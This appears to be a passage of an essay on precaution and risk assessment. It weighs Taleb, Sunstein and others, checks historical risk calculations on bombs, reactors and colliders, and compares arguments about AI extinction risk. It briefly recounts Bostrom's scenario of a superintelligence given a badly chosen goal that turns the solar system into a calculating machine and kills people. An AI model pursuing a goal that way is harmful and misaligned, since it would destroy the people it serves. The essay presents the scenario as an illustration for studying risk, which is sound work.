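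Taleb and his co-authors conclude that people must treat any genuine risk of ruin "as if it were inevitable". This goes too far for a risk that people take only once, because such a risk doesn't accumulate. They answer that people who find one such risk reasonable will find the next one reasonable too. That is a fair point, but it supports a limit on the total risk. A society that expects to face 100 such decisions and wants to keep the overall risk of ruin below 1% can accept a risk of about 0.01% in each.

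The paper's second argument is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite and no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it. But doing nothing also carries some chance of ruin, for instance from an asteroid. Every option would then have infinite expected harm, and nobody could rank them. It makes more sense to compare the chances of ruin directly. A technology for deflecting asteroids might then be worth some risk of causing ruin itself, but only a tiny one, because the natural risk of human extinction is very low.

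### The precautionary principle and Sunstein's objection

Governments have turned this kind of reasoning into the precautionary principle, which has many versions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) places them on a scale from weak to strong in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. The *weak principle* is that a lack of decisive evidence of harm is not a reason to refuse to regulate. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, for example, states should not put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage merely because scientists are not fully certain.

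The *strong principle* requires precautions against a possible harm and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The usual example is the Wingspread Declaration, which scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued after a 1998 meeting in Wisconsin. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* points out that the strong principle, unlike the weak one, also covers harms that are neither serious nor irreversible.

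Versions also differ in what they allow or require governments to do. Sunstein borrows a list from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the mildest version, regulators may act despite uncertainty. Stricter versions require them to set limits with a margin of safety or to mandate the best available technology. The strictest requires them to prohibit an activity unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk.

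Sunstein accepts the weak principle and calls it a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. Sunstein objects to the strong principle, which he takes to require regulation whenever a risk is scientifically plausible, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it "leads in no direction at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing.

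Nuclear power is one of Sunstein's examples. Suppose a government refuses to license reactors because one might melt down. Power companies may then burn more coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate, so the strong principle forbids that too. If the government allows neither, homes and hospitals may go without electricity, and the principle forbids that as well.

Sunstein thinks people miss this because they consider only some of the risks. They tend to dislike losing what they have more than missing out on a gain, and they think nature is safer than it is. They also pay most attention to dangers that come easily to mind, so they worry about air travel and forget about heat waves. No country takes precautions against everything. When Sunstein was writing, Europe was stricter than the United States about hormones in beef, and the United States was stricter about mad cow disease.

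Taleb and his co-authors reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. If only one option threatens ruin, a principle that applies only to ruin forbids that option and leaves the others open. This answers the objection in many cases, including the choice between reactors and coal if the damage from both stays limited. It fails if both options threaten ruin. For example, someone might argue that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet could be disastrous, but that the warming could be too. Taleb and his co-authors would rather remove the cause of a threat than add a new intervention, so they would presumably prefer to burn less fuel. But people can't remove the cause of some threats, such as an asteroid.

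Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong principle as a way of shifting the burden of proof on safety to firms, so that they have to research the risks they create. On this reading, the principle doesn't forbid everything, because a firm can satisfy it. But as Sunstein notes, the result depends on what the firm has to prove. The principle again leads to paralysis if the firm must prove that there is no risk at all, but it gives useful guidance if the firm must show, for example, that a new pesticide is safer than the one it replaces.

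The principle could also be limited to harms with a credible mechanism. Sunstein's version already requires some scientific plausibility, but he sets the threshold very low. A higher threshold would leave a regulator with fewer dangers to compare, though perhaps still more than one.

### What makes an expectation credible

Precaution still requires evidence, even when it is limited to risks of ruin. Critics have asked whether people should also take precautions against the Loch Ness monster, since nobody has proved that it doesn't exist. Taleb and his co-authors reply that a monster could do harm only in Loch Ness. This is true, but anyone can invent a monster that would destroy the world. The better reply is that there is no good reason to believe that either monster exists.

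A known mechanism is often the best reason to expect a harm, because people can check its steps one at a time, as biologists have begun to do for mirror bacteria. Long chains of reasoning are weaker than they look. If a forecast needs five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five hold is about 33%. But a harm could happen in more than one way, so a mistake in one chain doesn't prove that people are safe.

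Sometimes physicists can calculate whether a harm is possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people on the project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Scientists now know that this could not have happened, but Bostrom still calls it the first man-made existential risk because people have to act on what they know at the time. The bomb's designers could estimate whether burning air would lose energy faster than it produced energy, and they found that it would. Such a calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are, and finding out how often these calculations and warnings have been right requires looking at the historical record.

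People can also look for a similar case in nature or in a laboratory. Bostrom describes how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed all the unvaccinated mice it infected and half the vaccinated ones. The virus doesn't affect people, but it is related to smallpox, and scientists suspected that a similar change would make smallpox deadlier. The mouse result is evidence about smallpox, though weaker than evidence from smallpox itself.

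An analogue can also be reassuring. Some people feared that particle accelerators might create a tiny black hole or a form of matter that would destroy the Earth. Cosmic rays have been colliding at far higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. Bostrom finds this more reassuring than theory alone, but warns that the danger might depend on something other than energy, which an experiment might bring about in a new way.

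Other expectations rest on little more than a story. In one of Bostrom's examples, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing the person who asked. The story illustrates a possible mechanism, in which people give a very capable system a badly chosen goal, but it is not evidence that this will happen. Each part of the mechanism needs its own support. Bostrom explicitly assumes one part, that the system's intelligence would give it enough power to do this.

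Jonas thought such stories had a different use. Dinneen explains that Jonas wanted people to imagine terrible futures because they often discover what they value by seeing it threatened. A bare possibility is enough for that purpose, and Jonas treated these scenarios as illustrations, not proofs. But the scenarios don't show how likely people are to lose what they value. Before applying Jonas's rule about doom and bliss, people need a way to set aside unsupported prophecies of doom, and Hansson has proposed tests for this.

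How much restraint an expectation justifies depends partly on how good the evidence is. Sunstein suggests that weak evidence of harm might support only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. It also depends on what restraint would sacrifice, including whether people can change their minds later, which economists call option value. A ban on making mirror bacteria would sacrifice little at present, because nobody can make them yet and chemists can still develop drugs from mirror molecules. A ban on a crop that millions of people already eat would need much better evidence.

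## How often warnings and risk calculations have been right

Predictive assessors ask people to act on reasoning about harms that nobody has seen. Physicists and engineers have used such reasoning to calculate the risks of bombs, reactors and particle colliders, and biologists have used it to warn about organisms before making them. People can now compare many of these predictions with what happened.

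### The atmosphere and the atomic bomb

The worry that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere came from Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, who suggested in 1942 that the heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and that each fusion would heat more air. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Teller's colleague Hans Bethe didn't believe this "from the first minute" and found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

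Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out a fuller calculation in a Los Alamos report in 1946, a year after the first bomb test. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nuclei would react practically every time they collided. Even so, hot air at any temperature would lose energy as radiation faster than the reaction released it. The margin was narrowest at about 100 billion degrees, where the air would lose energy about 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. No bomb then planned could have heated enough air to that temperature.

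The three physicists who calculated that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere were right. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* explains that no nuclear bomb can create the necessary conditions, and countries have since exploded more than 500 nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, the largest about 2,000 times as powerful as the first. But this success can't show that such calculations are generally reliable, because if one had been badly wrong, nobody would have survived to record the error. The physicists thought their complex argument lacked a satisfactory experimental basis and recommended more work. Their report stayed secret until 1973, so few outsiders could check it.

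### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, the designers expected it to release between 4 and 8 megatons (a megaton is the energy released by a million tons of TNT), with 6 as their best guess, but it released 15. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* reports that fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and reached islanders, American servicemen and a Japanese fishing boat, one of whose crew died.

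The best guess was wrong by a factor of 2.5. The range was arguably the worse mistake, because safety planners rely on the highest figure the designers think possible.

The usual explanation is that the designers misunderstood the bomb's lithium fuel. Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, for example, says that scientists did not realise how much the fuel would add to the explosion. In most versions, they counted on one form of lithium, lithium-6, and neglected lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium. Fast neutrons can split lithium-7 too, producing tritium, which fuses easily.

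Bates and Chadwick, who work at Los Alamos, reject this explanation in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project* (2024). They accept that scientists knew little about lithium-7 before the test. But in modern computer models of the bomb, lithium-7 reactions add little to the explosion, and a colleague at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, got similar results with different models. Bates and Chadwick suspect that the designers misjudged how the bomb's materials would behave under extreme conditions, but there are few records and the real reason may never be known. For decades, then, people drew the wrong lesson from a failure they had observed and measured. This is also a problem for constructivists, who rely on tracing failures to their causes.

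The bomb's designers were off by a factor of 2.5, which was larger than the narrowest margin in the same laboratory's calculation about the atmosphere. That calculation was still safer to rely on, because the physicists chose values for the uncertain quantities that exaggerated the danger, whereas the designers were trying to make an accurate prediction.

### Melting reactor cores

The worst accidents at nuclear power stations happen when a reactor's core overheats and melts. Officials wanted to know how likely this was long before they had enough experience to count cases. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an estimate from the 1960s, based on the short operating record, that put the chance of a major accident at no more than one in 500 years of operation. A second estimate, which combined judgement, failure data and diagrams of reactor systems,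 put it between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion per year. Regulatory staff thought the estimates useless. The American Nuclear Society points out that even at the highest odds in the second estimate, a reactor running since the age of the dinosaurs might have had just one accident.

Norman Rasmussen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led a much more careful attempt, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). Sixty people worked on it over three years. They drew *fault trees*, diagrams that start from an accident and work back to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. By combining the failure rates of the parts, they estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They thought their probabilities might be wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

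| Basis | Chance of a serious accident per reactor per year |
|---|---|
| Operating record, 1960s | At most 1 in 500 |
| Judgement, failure data and diagrams, 1960s | 1 in 100 million or less |
| Laplace's rule, applied to the record in 1975 | About 1 in 200 |
| Fault trees, 1975 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| What had happened by 2012 | Between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 |

The last row comes from *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, which counts three to five core-damage accidents in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. The total depends on whether the three damaged cores at Fukushima in Japan count as one accident or three.

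Rasmussen's team therefore seems to have been too optimistic by a factor of roughly four to ten. But three accidents are too few to give a reliable rate, and one of them, Chernobyl, involved a Soviet design that the team did not study. American power companies have had one such accident, at Three Mile Island, in roughly 4,500 reactor-years since commercial operation began. Even if the team's figure was right, the chance of at least one such accident in that many reactor-years was about 20%.

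A strict constructivist in 1975 would have had only about 200 reactor-years of experience to judge from, without a single melted core. Applying Laplace's rule to that record gives a chance of about 1 in 200 per reactor-year, which was 10 to 25 times too high. The fault trees came closer, but they underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous error. The diagrams from the 1960s were much further off than either.

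Engineers did worse at predicting the largest accidents. *Exploring the limits* also finds that accidents costing more than $1 billion happened about 100 times as often as the standard models implied. Analysts usually assessed each reactor separately, but in 2011 a single tsunami disabled the cooling of three reactors at Fukushima. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette calculate in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) that this disaster caused nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 nuclear accidents in their database, which goes back to 1946.

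Fault trees also leave out failures that nobody thinks of. In a later study, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission named several that engineers had not fully recognised in 1975, such as failing seals on coolant pumps. But engineers had also discovered new ways to stop an accident once it had begun. The Commission advised caution about calculated frequencies below 1 in 100,000 a year. In a history of the subject, it says that fault trees were good at revealing unexpected weaknesses, but that the calculated odds were realistic only if engineers had enough data and imagination.

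### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, propose a way to allow for such mistakes. When a scientist calculates that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, that is really its chance if the scientist's argument is sound. Let X mean that the catastrophe happens and A mean that the argument is sound. Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

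Here P(X|A) is the probability of X if A is true, and it is the only one of these quantities the scientist has calculated.

Suppose the argument looks very solid, so that there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe would be unlikely even if the argument were flawed, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 again. The possibilities then contribute as follows:

- If the argument is sound: 0.999 × 1 in a billion, or about 1 in a billion.
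- If the argument is flawed: 1 in 1,000 × 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the scientist's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. If the scientist had calculated a risk of 10%, that possibility would hardly have mattered. With claims of very reliable software, too, a small doubt about the claim dominated the estimate.

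The chance of a serious flaw in the scientist's work is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. Most were rounding or copying errors, so serious flaws must be rarer, but it is hard to believe they are as rare as one in a billion.

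The flaw can be in the calculation, the model or the underlying theory. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, rather than about 4.5 billion, using physics that did not yet include radioactivity. Ord and colleagues used Castle Bravo as their example of a faulty model, but gave the lithium explanation that Bates and Chadwick later rejected. Their explanation was mistaken, although the designers' model was still wrong.

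Ord and colleagues accept that their method might be mistaken. Even if there is a 90% chance that the original estimate of one in a billion is right, and a 10% chance that one in a million is right, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million.

When the calculated risk is one in a billion, a flawed argument can have overstated it by at most one in a billion, but may have understated it by far more. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that, under the formula, nobody should drop a pencil, because nobody can prove beyond all doubt that this won't destroy the world. They answer that keeping hold of the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out.

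The formula is much less useful for finding the actual risk, because nobody knows the value of P(X|not A). For example, before the RHIC particle collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that its chance of producing a dangerous form of matter was less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the physicists had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without considering that nobody could have observed its destruction. When Tegmark and Bostrom corrected this, the estimated risk fell to less than one in a trillion per year. So a mistake in a safety argument is a reason to check the argument again, but it is only sometimes a sign of danger.

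The Large Hadron Collider raised the same question in 2008. Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept an expected loss of at most 1,000 lives. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, the chance of the collider destroying the planet would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they thought nobody had justified a figure that low. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety analysis of the collider, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. The collider has run for years without disaster, but this would almost certainly have happened whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

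Independent arguments make a risk estimate more reliable than extra precision does. Mangano argues that any tiny black holes a particle collider made would evaporate immediately. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and then the ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago without harming it. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have already destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. If each argument had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But arguments can share a mistaken assumption, just as separately written programs can fail on the same inputs.

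### Biologists' warnings

Biologists have usually given warnings without numbers. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Berg put off the experiment, and in 1974 he and other scientists called for a pause in some work on *recombinant DNA*, which is DNA joined together from different sources. About 140 people met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter containment for experiments that seemed riskier and with weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory.

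They had a possible mechanism but no evidence that it would work. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health then tested it by putting the DNA of a mouse virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The DNA was far less infectious in this form than the virus itself. The institutes began to relax their rules in 1979. Companies have used recombinant bacteria to make human insulin since the early 1980s, and nobody has traced an epidemic to such bacteria.

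The original fears about recombinant DNA were probably exaggerated, since scientists have done vastly more experiments under looser rules without a disaster. The precautions may still have prevented one in the first few years. The pause did little harm, and scientists lifted it when they knew more. But not every recombinant organism is safe. Australian researchers, for example, used recombinant DNA to make a lethal mousepox virus.

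Adamala and colleagues warned about mirror bacteria before anyone could make them, and by 2026 scientists had apparently dropped the idea of making any. Their decision shows that many people found the argument persuasive, but it doesn't show that the argument was correct. If everyone keeps heeding the warning, nobody will ever test it directly. Biologists can still test parts of it. The mouse experiments are a good precedent because they did more to settle fears about recombinant DNA than further debate could have.

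### Alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution say that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described in this way and checked each one against scientific reviews. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the warning and scientists later had at least 67% confidence that the suspected risk did not exist. Their list of cases divides up like this:

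| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still uncertain or in dispute | 32 |
| No government had regulated it | 11 |
| Critics had considered only some of the risks | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

One of the four false alarms was swine flu. In January 1976 a new strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The strain resembled the virus that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Every known new strain had caused a major epidemic, and two theories about flu cycles also suggested that one was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people received the vaccine before officials stopped the programme because of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. It affected at least 1 in 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer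 than 1 in a million others. The epidemic never came. The experts had relied largely on past epidemics, so relying on a record of past harm can also produce false alarms.

The other three were a warning label on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats, but apparently not in people; a long delay in approving irradiated food; and extra maize that American farmers planted in 1971 as a precaution against a crop disease, which did much less damage than officials expected.

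Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that governments wrongly ignored, but their sample cannot support this. Critics chose the cases, and most came from a handful of publications, so the figure of 4 in 88 mainly measures how well those critics chose their examples. The sample also omits recombinant DNA, probably the best-known candidate for a false alarm in biology. Measuring how often warnings are right would require a list of warnings drawn up before the outcomes were known.

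The definition also keeps the number of false alarms low. Large studies found no link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, but Hansen and Tickner do not count this warning as a false alarm because no government restricted the vaccine. That is reasonable in a study of regulation, but the warning was still false, and it led many British parents not to vaccinate their children. Some of the 32 undecided cases may also turn out to be false alarms. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

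Hansen and Tickner's list is better evidence about the critics. Wildavsky, for example, had dismissed the dangers of acid rain and global warming, but Hansen and Tickner found both dangers to be real.

The list also includes damage to the ozone layer, one of the clearest successes of prediction. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out from laboratory measurements that the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would rise into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any such loss. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the ozone over part of Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Molina and Rowland were right about the cause, but existing models had predicted only a slow loss of a few per cent because they left out reactions on ice clouds.

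### Forecasts about AI

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree more about how history and technology develop than about technical facts. They describe an early forecast by the historian Henry Adams, who noticed how quickly coal production was doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. In 1909 he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. That date has passed, and technology has advanced enormously, but the infinite progress he predicted has not occurred.

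Most forecasters have recently made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress in AI. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts. Members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more optimistic than most, but he predicted that AI systems would score 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September.

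These forecasts were about things like test scores and revenue, so they don't show whether people also underestimate the harm AI will do. They also covered the same 18 months and depended on the same burst of progress, so they are closer to one test of forecasters' judgement than to dozens. Someone who now expects even faster progress could easily overestimate it.

Many researchers feared that chatbots would help people without training make biological weapons. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), Hong and colleagues tested part of this fear with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

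A trial of this size could easily miss a moderate effect. If AI raised the success rate from 10% to 15%, for example, the difference would usually be too small to distinguish from chance. We also learn little from the trial about trained biologists, who might use the same advice more effectively. And it tested models from mid-2025, which developers have since replaced with much more capable ones.

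## Arguments from ignorance on both sides

Some technologies have neither a useful failure record nor a forecast that anyone has been able to check. People sometimes treat this ignorance as a reason in itself. Some say we should stop because nobody knows what will happen, and others say we should go ahead for the same reason. Their opposite conclusions must therefore depend on something besides the ignorance they share.

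Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, studies a closely related kind of reasoning, the *mere possibility argument*, which draws a conclusion about what to do from the bare possibility of an outcome. It comes in a negative and a positive version:

- Nanotechnology can lead to devices that control people's minds. Nobody should bring that about, so nobody should develop nanotechnology.
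- Nanotechnology can lead to devices that clear blocked arteries. People should bring that about, so they should develop nanotechnology.

Anyone who accepts one of these arguments because of its form has to accept the other, even though the two contradict each other. Hansson noticed that enthusiasts for nanotechnology and its critics were each well aware of the uncertainty in the other side's predictions but played down the uncertainty in their own.

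Some mere possibility arguments are still good. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. The argument works because the danger comes from pulling the trigger, and because he loses nothing by not pulling it. The second condition rarely holds for decisions about technology, since restraint usually means giving up some benefit.

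### Cowen and Alexander

Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (March 2023) that uncertainty about AI's effects is a reason to go ahead with it. He compares AI with fire, fossil fuels and the printing press. Nobody who saw the first printed books had any real idea what printing would change. It made the scientific revolution possible and also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but Cowen thinks we would still choose to have it if we could replay history. He thinks we are equally unable to foresee the long-term effects of AI, so the right response to predictions of extinction is "radical agnosticism". In his view, extinction is a distant possibility, but so is every other specific future. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", although he also supports research on making AI safe and has funded some of it.

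The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander replied within days in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Marginal Revolution, Cowen's blog). The *safe uncertainty fallacy* is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 33%, so he too thought that people would probably survive, but he objected to inferring this from uncertainty. He argued that if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, nobody would be reassured by being unable to predict what it would do.

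Alexander said he had trouble finding a strong version of Cowen's argument, and tried three readings:

- **Inventions hardly ever kill everyone, so without strong evidence we should assume that AI won't.** Alexander answers that nobody has a base rate for something that has never happened before, and that people who look for the nearest thing to one can come up with very different figures.
- **Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so its chance is about 1%.** The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion or buy uranium for their reactor. If this reasoning were sound, anyone could halve the danger by thinking up another hundred stories. The stories are not equally likely or equally specific, so counting them tells us nothing.
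- **Nobody has proved that AI will kill everyone, so we should treat the chance as zero.** Early in the Covid pandemic, some doctors said there was no evidence that the new virus could spread between people, when nobody had yet done a study to find out.

A lack of evidence for a claim is some evidence against it if people have looked in the right place. Suppose someone thinks it 50% likely that a virus spreads between people. If a study that would detect such spread nine times out of ten finds none, the probability should fall to about 9%. If nobody has done the study, it should stay at 50%. Anyone who argues that "nobody has shown that it's dangerous" or that "nobody has shown that it's safe" needs to explain what a search would have found by now.

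Without such an explanation, the two sides are only arguing about the burden of proof. A reader of Astral Codex Ten called this "null hypothesis football". Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, places the burden on the worriers. He thinks they need a more convincing case before asking people to give up freedom for safety.

### A stronger version of Cowen's argument

Cowen called Alexander's account a "gross misrepresentation". In Marginal Revolution's *Thursday assorted links* (2023), he complained that Alexander had ignored his main point, that AI is coming anyway, and also his point about China. With those restored, the argument goes roughly as follows:

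1. The calm decades that most Americans remember are ending, whatever anyone does about AI.
2. So a future in which America stops developing AI is also radically uncertain.
3. So uncertainty is no reason to prefer stopping.
4. Going ahead has large benefits, and if America waits, China may take the lead.
5. So America should go ahead.

This argument does not commit the safe uncertainty fallacy, because the uncertainties on the two sides only cancel out and the conclusion rests on the benefits. It also explains Cowen's answer to people who ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land, which is that nobody has the option of staying on the ground.

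The third step is the weak one, because two futures can both be unpredictable without being equally likely to end in disaster. A traveller choosing between two unfamiliar bridges may not know how strong either is, but should still avoid the one with a crack in it. Someone who has a specific reason to think that very capable AI could kill everyone can therefore accept Cowen's first two steps and reject the conclusion. People may also be able to go ahead with AI more slowly. Cowen thought in 2023 that no international agreement was possible, but that was a political forecast, so his own doubts about forecasting apply to it too.

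Cowen makes other forecasts too. In Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI*, the philosopher Justin Weinberg points out that it is a bold prediction to say AI will overturn most people's lives as unpredictably as fire did. Cowen also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, which is hard to reconcile with radical agnosticism. Weinberg thinks technical changes may be easier to foresee than social ones. In 1950 *Popular Mechanics* predicted video calls, but also that the "housewife of 2000" would clean her waterproof sofa with a hose.

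Cowen argues that destruction is easier to describe than adaptation. People in 1900 trying to imagine a world with a billion cars would have thought of crashes much sooner than of driving tests, traffic lights, insurance and crumple zones. Cowen draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge a society uses is scattered among millions of people, so no single planner can collect it. Adaptation depends on that scattered knowledge, and nobody can describe in advance how it will happen. Someone who thinks about the future for long enough may therefore imagine more and more disasters and become more pessimistic without learning anything about the world.

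This is a good reason to distrust pessimism that comes from imagination alone, but it doesn't tell us how much to discount a warning, and it has little force against warnings based on a mechanism whose steps people have tested. Cowen's explanation also partly undermines his conclusion. He says that destruction is easier to imagine because it is easier to destroy than to create, but if destroying is easier, that is also a reason to expect more destruction.

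### Dividing up the possibilities

Cowen is right that every sufficiently specific future is unlikely, but a broad outcome can still be likely because it includes many specific futures. A ninety-year-old woman is very likely to die within ten years, even though most particular causes of death are unlikely in that time. "AI kills everyone" is also a broad outcome, so its probability could be high even if each detailed story about it is improbable.

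Alexander has the opposite trouble. He says that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, and his example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" This applies the *principle of indifference*, which tells people to give equal probabilities to a set of possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. The answer then depends on how they draw up the set:

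| Possibilities listed | Chance that AI kills everyone |
|---|---|
| It kills everyone; it doesn't | 50% |
| It kills everyone; it kills many people but not all; it kills few or none | 33% |
| As above, with "few or none" split into "life improves greatly" and "life changes little" | 25% |

The rule can even contradict itself. Someone who knows nothing about bloxors is equally uncertain whether they are entirely red, entirely blue or entirely green. If each statement is given a 50% probability, the total is 150%, although at most one of them can be true.

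Sticking to measurable quantities doesn't help. Suppose a train takes between one and two hours to travel 100 miles, and nothing else is known. If every journey time is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it takes less than 90 minutes. But its average speed is between 50 and 100 miles an hour, and if every speed is equally likely, the chance of a journey under 90 minutes is 67%. Total ignorance about the time should mean total ignorance about the speed, yet the two assumptions give different answers.

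There is some case for answering 50% when asked whether bloxors are greeblic, because the questioner could just as easily have asked whether they are ungreeblic. But nobody is that ignorant about AI, since people know what the words mean and know something about computers, governments and past disasters. Alexander objects to counting alien stories because they aren't equally likely, and the same objection applies equally well to splitting the future into "everyone dies" and "everyone doesn't".

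In practice Alexander doesn't use the rule for AI, since he reached his 33% by thinking about the question for a long time. His better point is that even a vague estimate needs a reason. He complains that Cowen's "distant possibility" could mean 1%, the 5–10% that a survey suggested was typical among AI researchers, or even 33%, and that these would call for very different responses.

### Choosing a reference class

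Many people would look for that reason in past cases, but they first have to decide which cases to count. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. An insurer could class a 40-year-old mountaineer with a heart condition with other 40-year-olds, other mountaineers, or other heart patients, and each group has a different death rate. The class of 40-year-old mountaineers with heart conditions fits best, but it may contain only three people, too few to give a reliable rate.

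Alexander illustrates this with two base rates for AI. People have made about a hundred major inventions since they took up farming, and none has killed everyone, which suggests a rate of about 0%. But one human-like species has also given rise to a more intelligent one about a dozen times, and by Alexander's count the successor wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a rate of about 100%.

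Laplace's rule makes these figures less extreme. A hundred inventions without an extinction give a probability of about 1% that the next one will cause an extinction, and twelve extinctions out of twelve give about 93%. An assessor who is 90% sure that AI belongs with the inventions, and gives the other 10% to the successor species, gets a total of about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the class the assessor thinks is probably wrong. How the assessor weighs the classes therefore matters far more than the counts within them.

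Both lists are also weaker than they look. Most inventions, such as the plough, could never have killed everyone, so their harmlessness is poor evidence about one that might. The fossil record seldom shows why an early human species disappeared. Some may have evolved into their successors, and others may have died out because the climate changed.

Members of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis" and say that the only winning move is not to play. That seems too pessimistic, because some classes are better than others: their members share more of whatever produces the outcome. But even a constructivist who wants to rely only on the record needs some theory to decide which record to use. An engineer, for example, has to understand how airbags work to tell whether an older model is comparable with a new one.

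### Technology's good record so far

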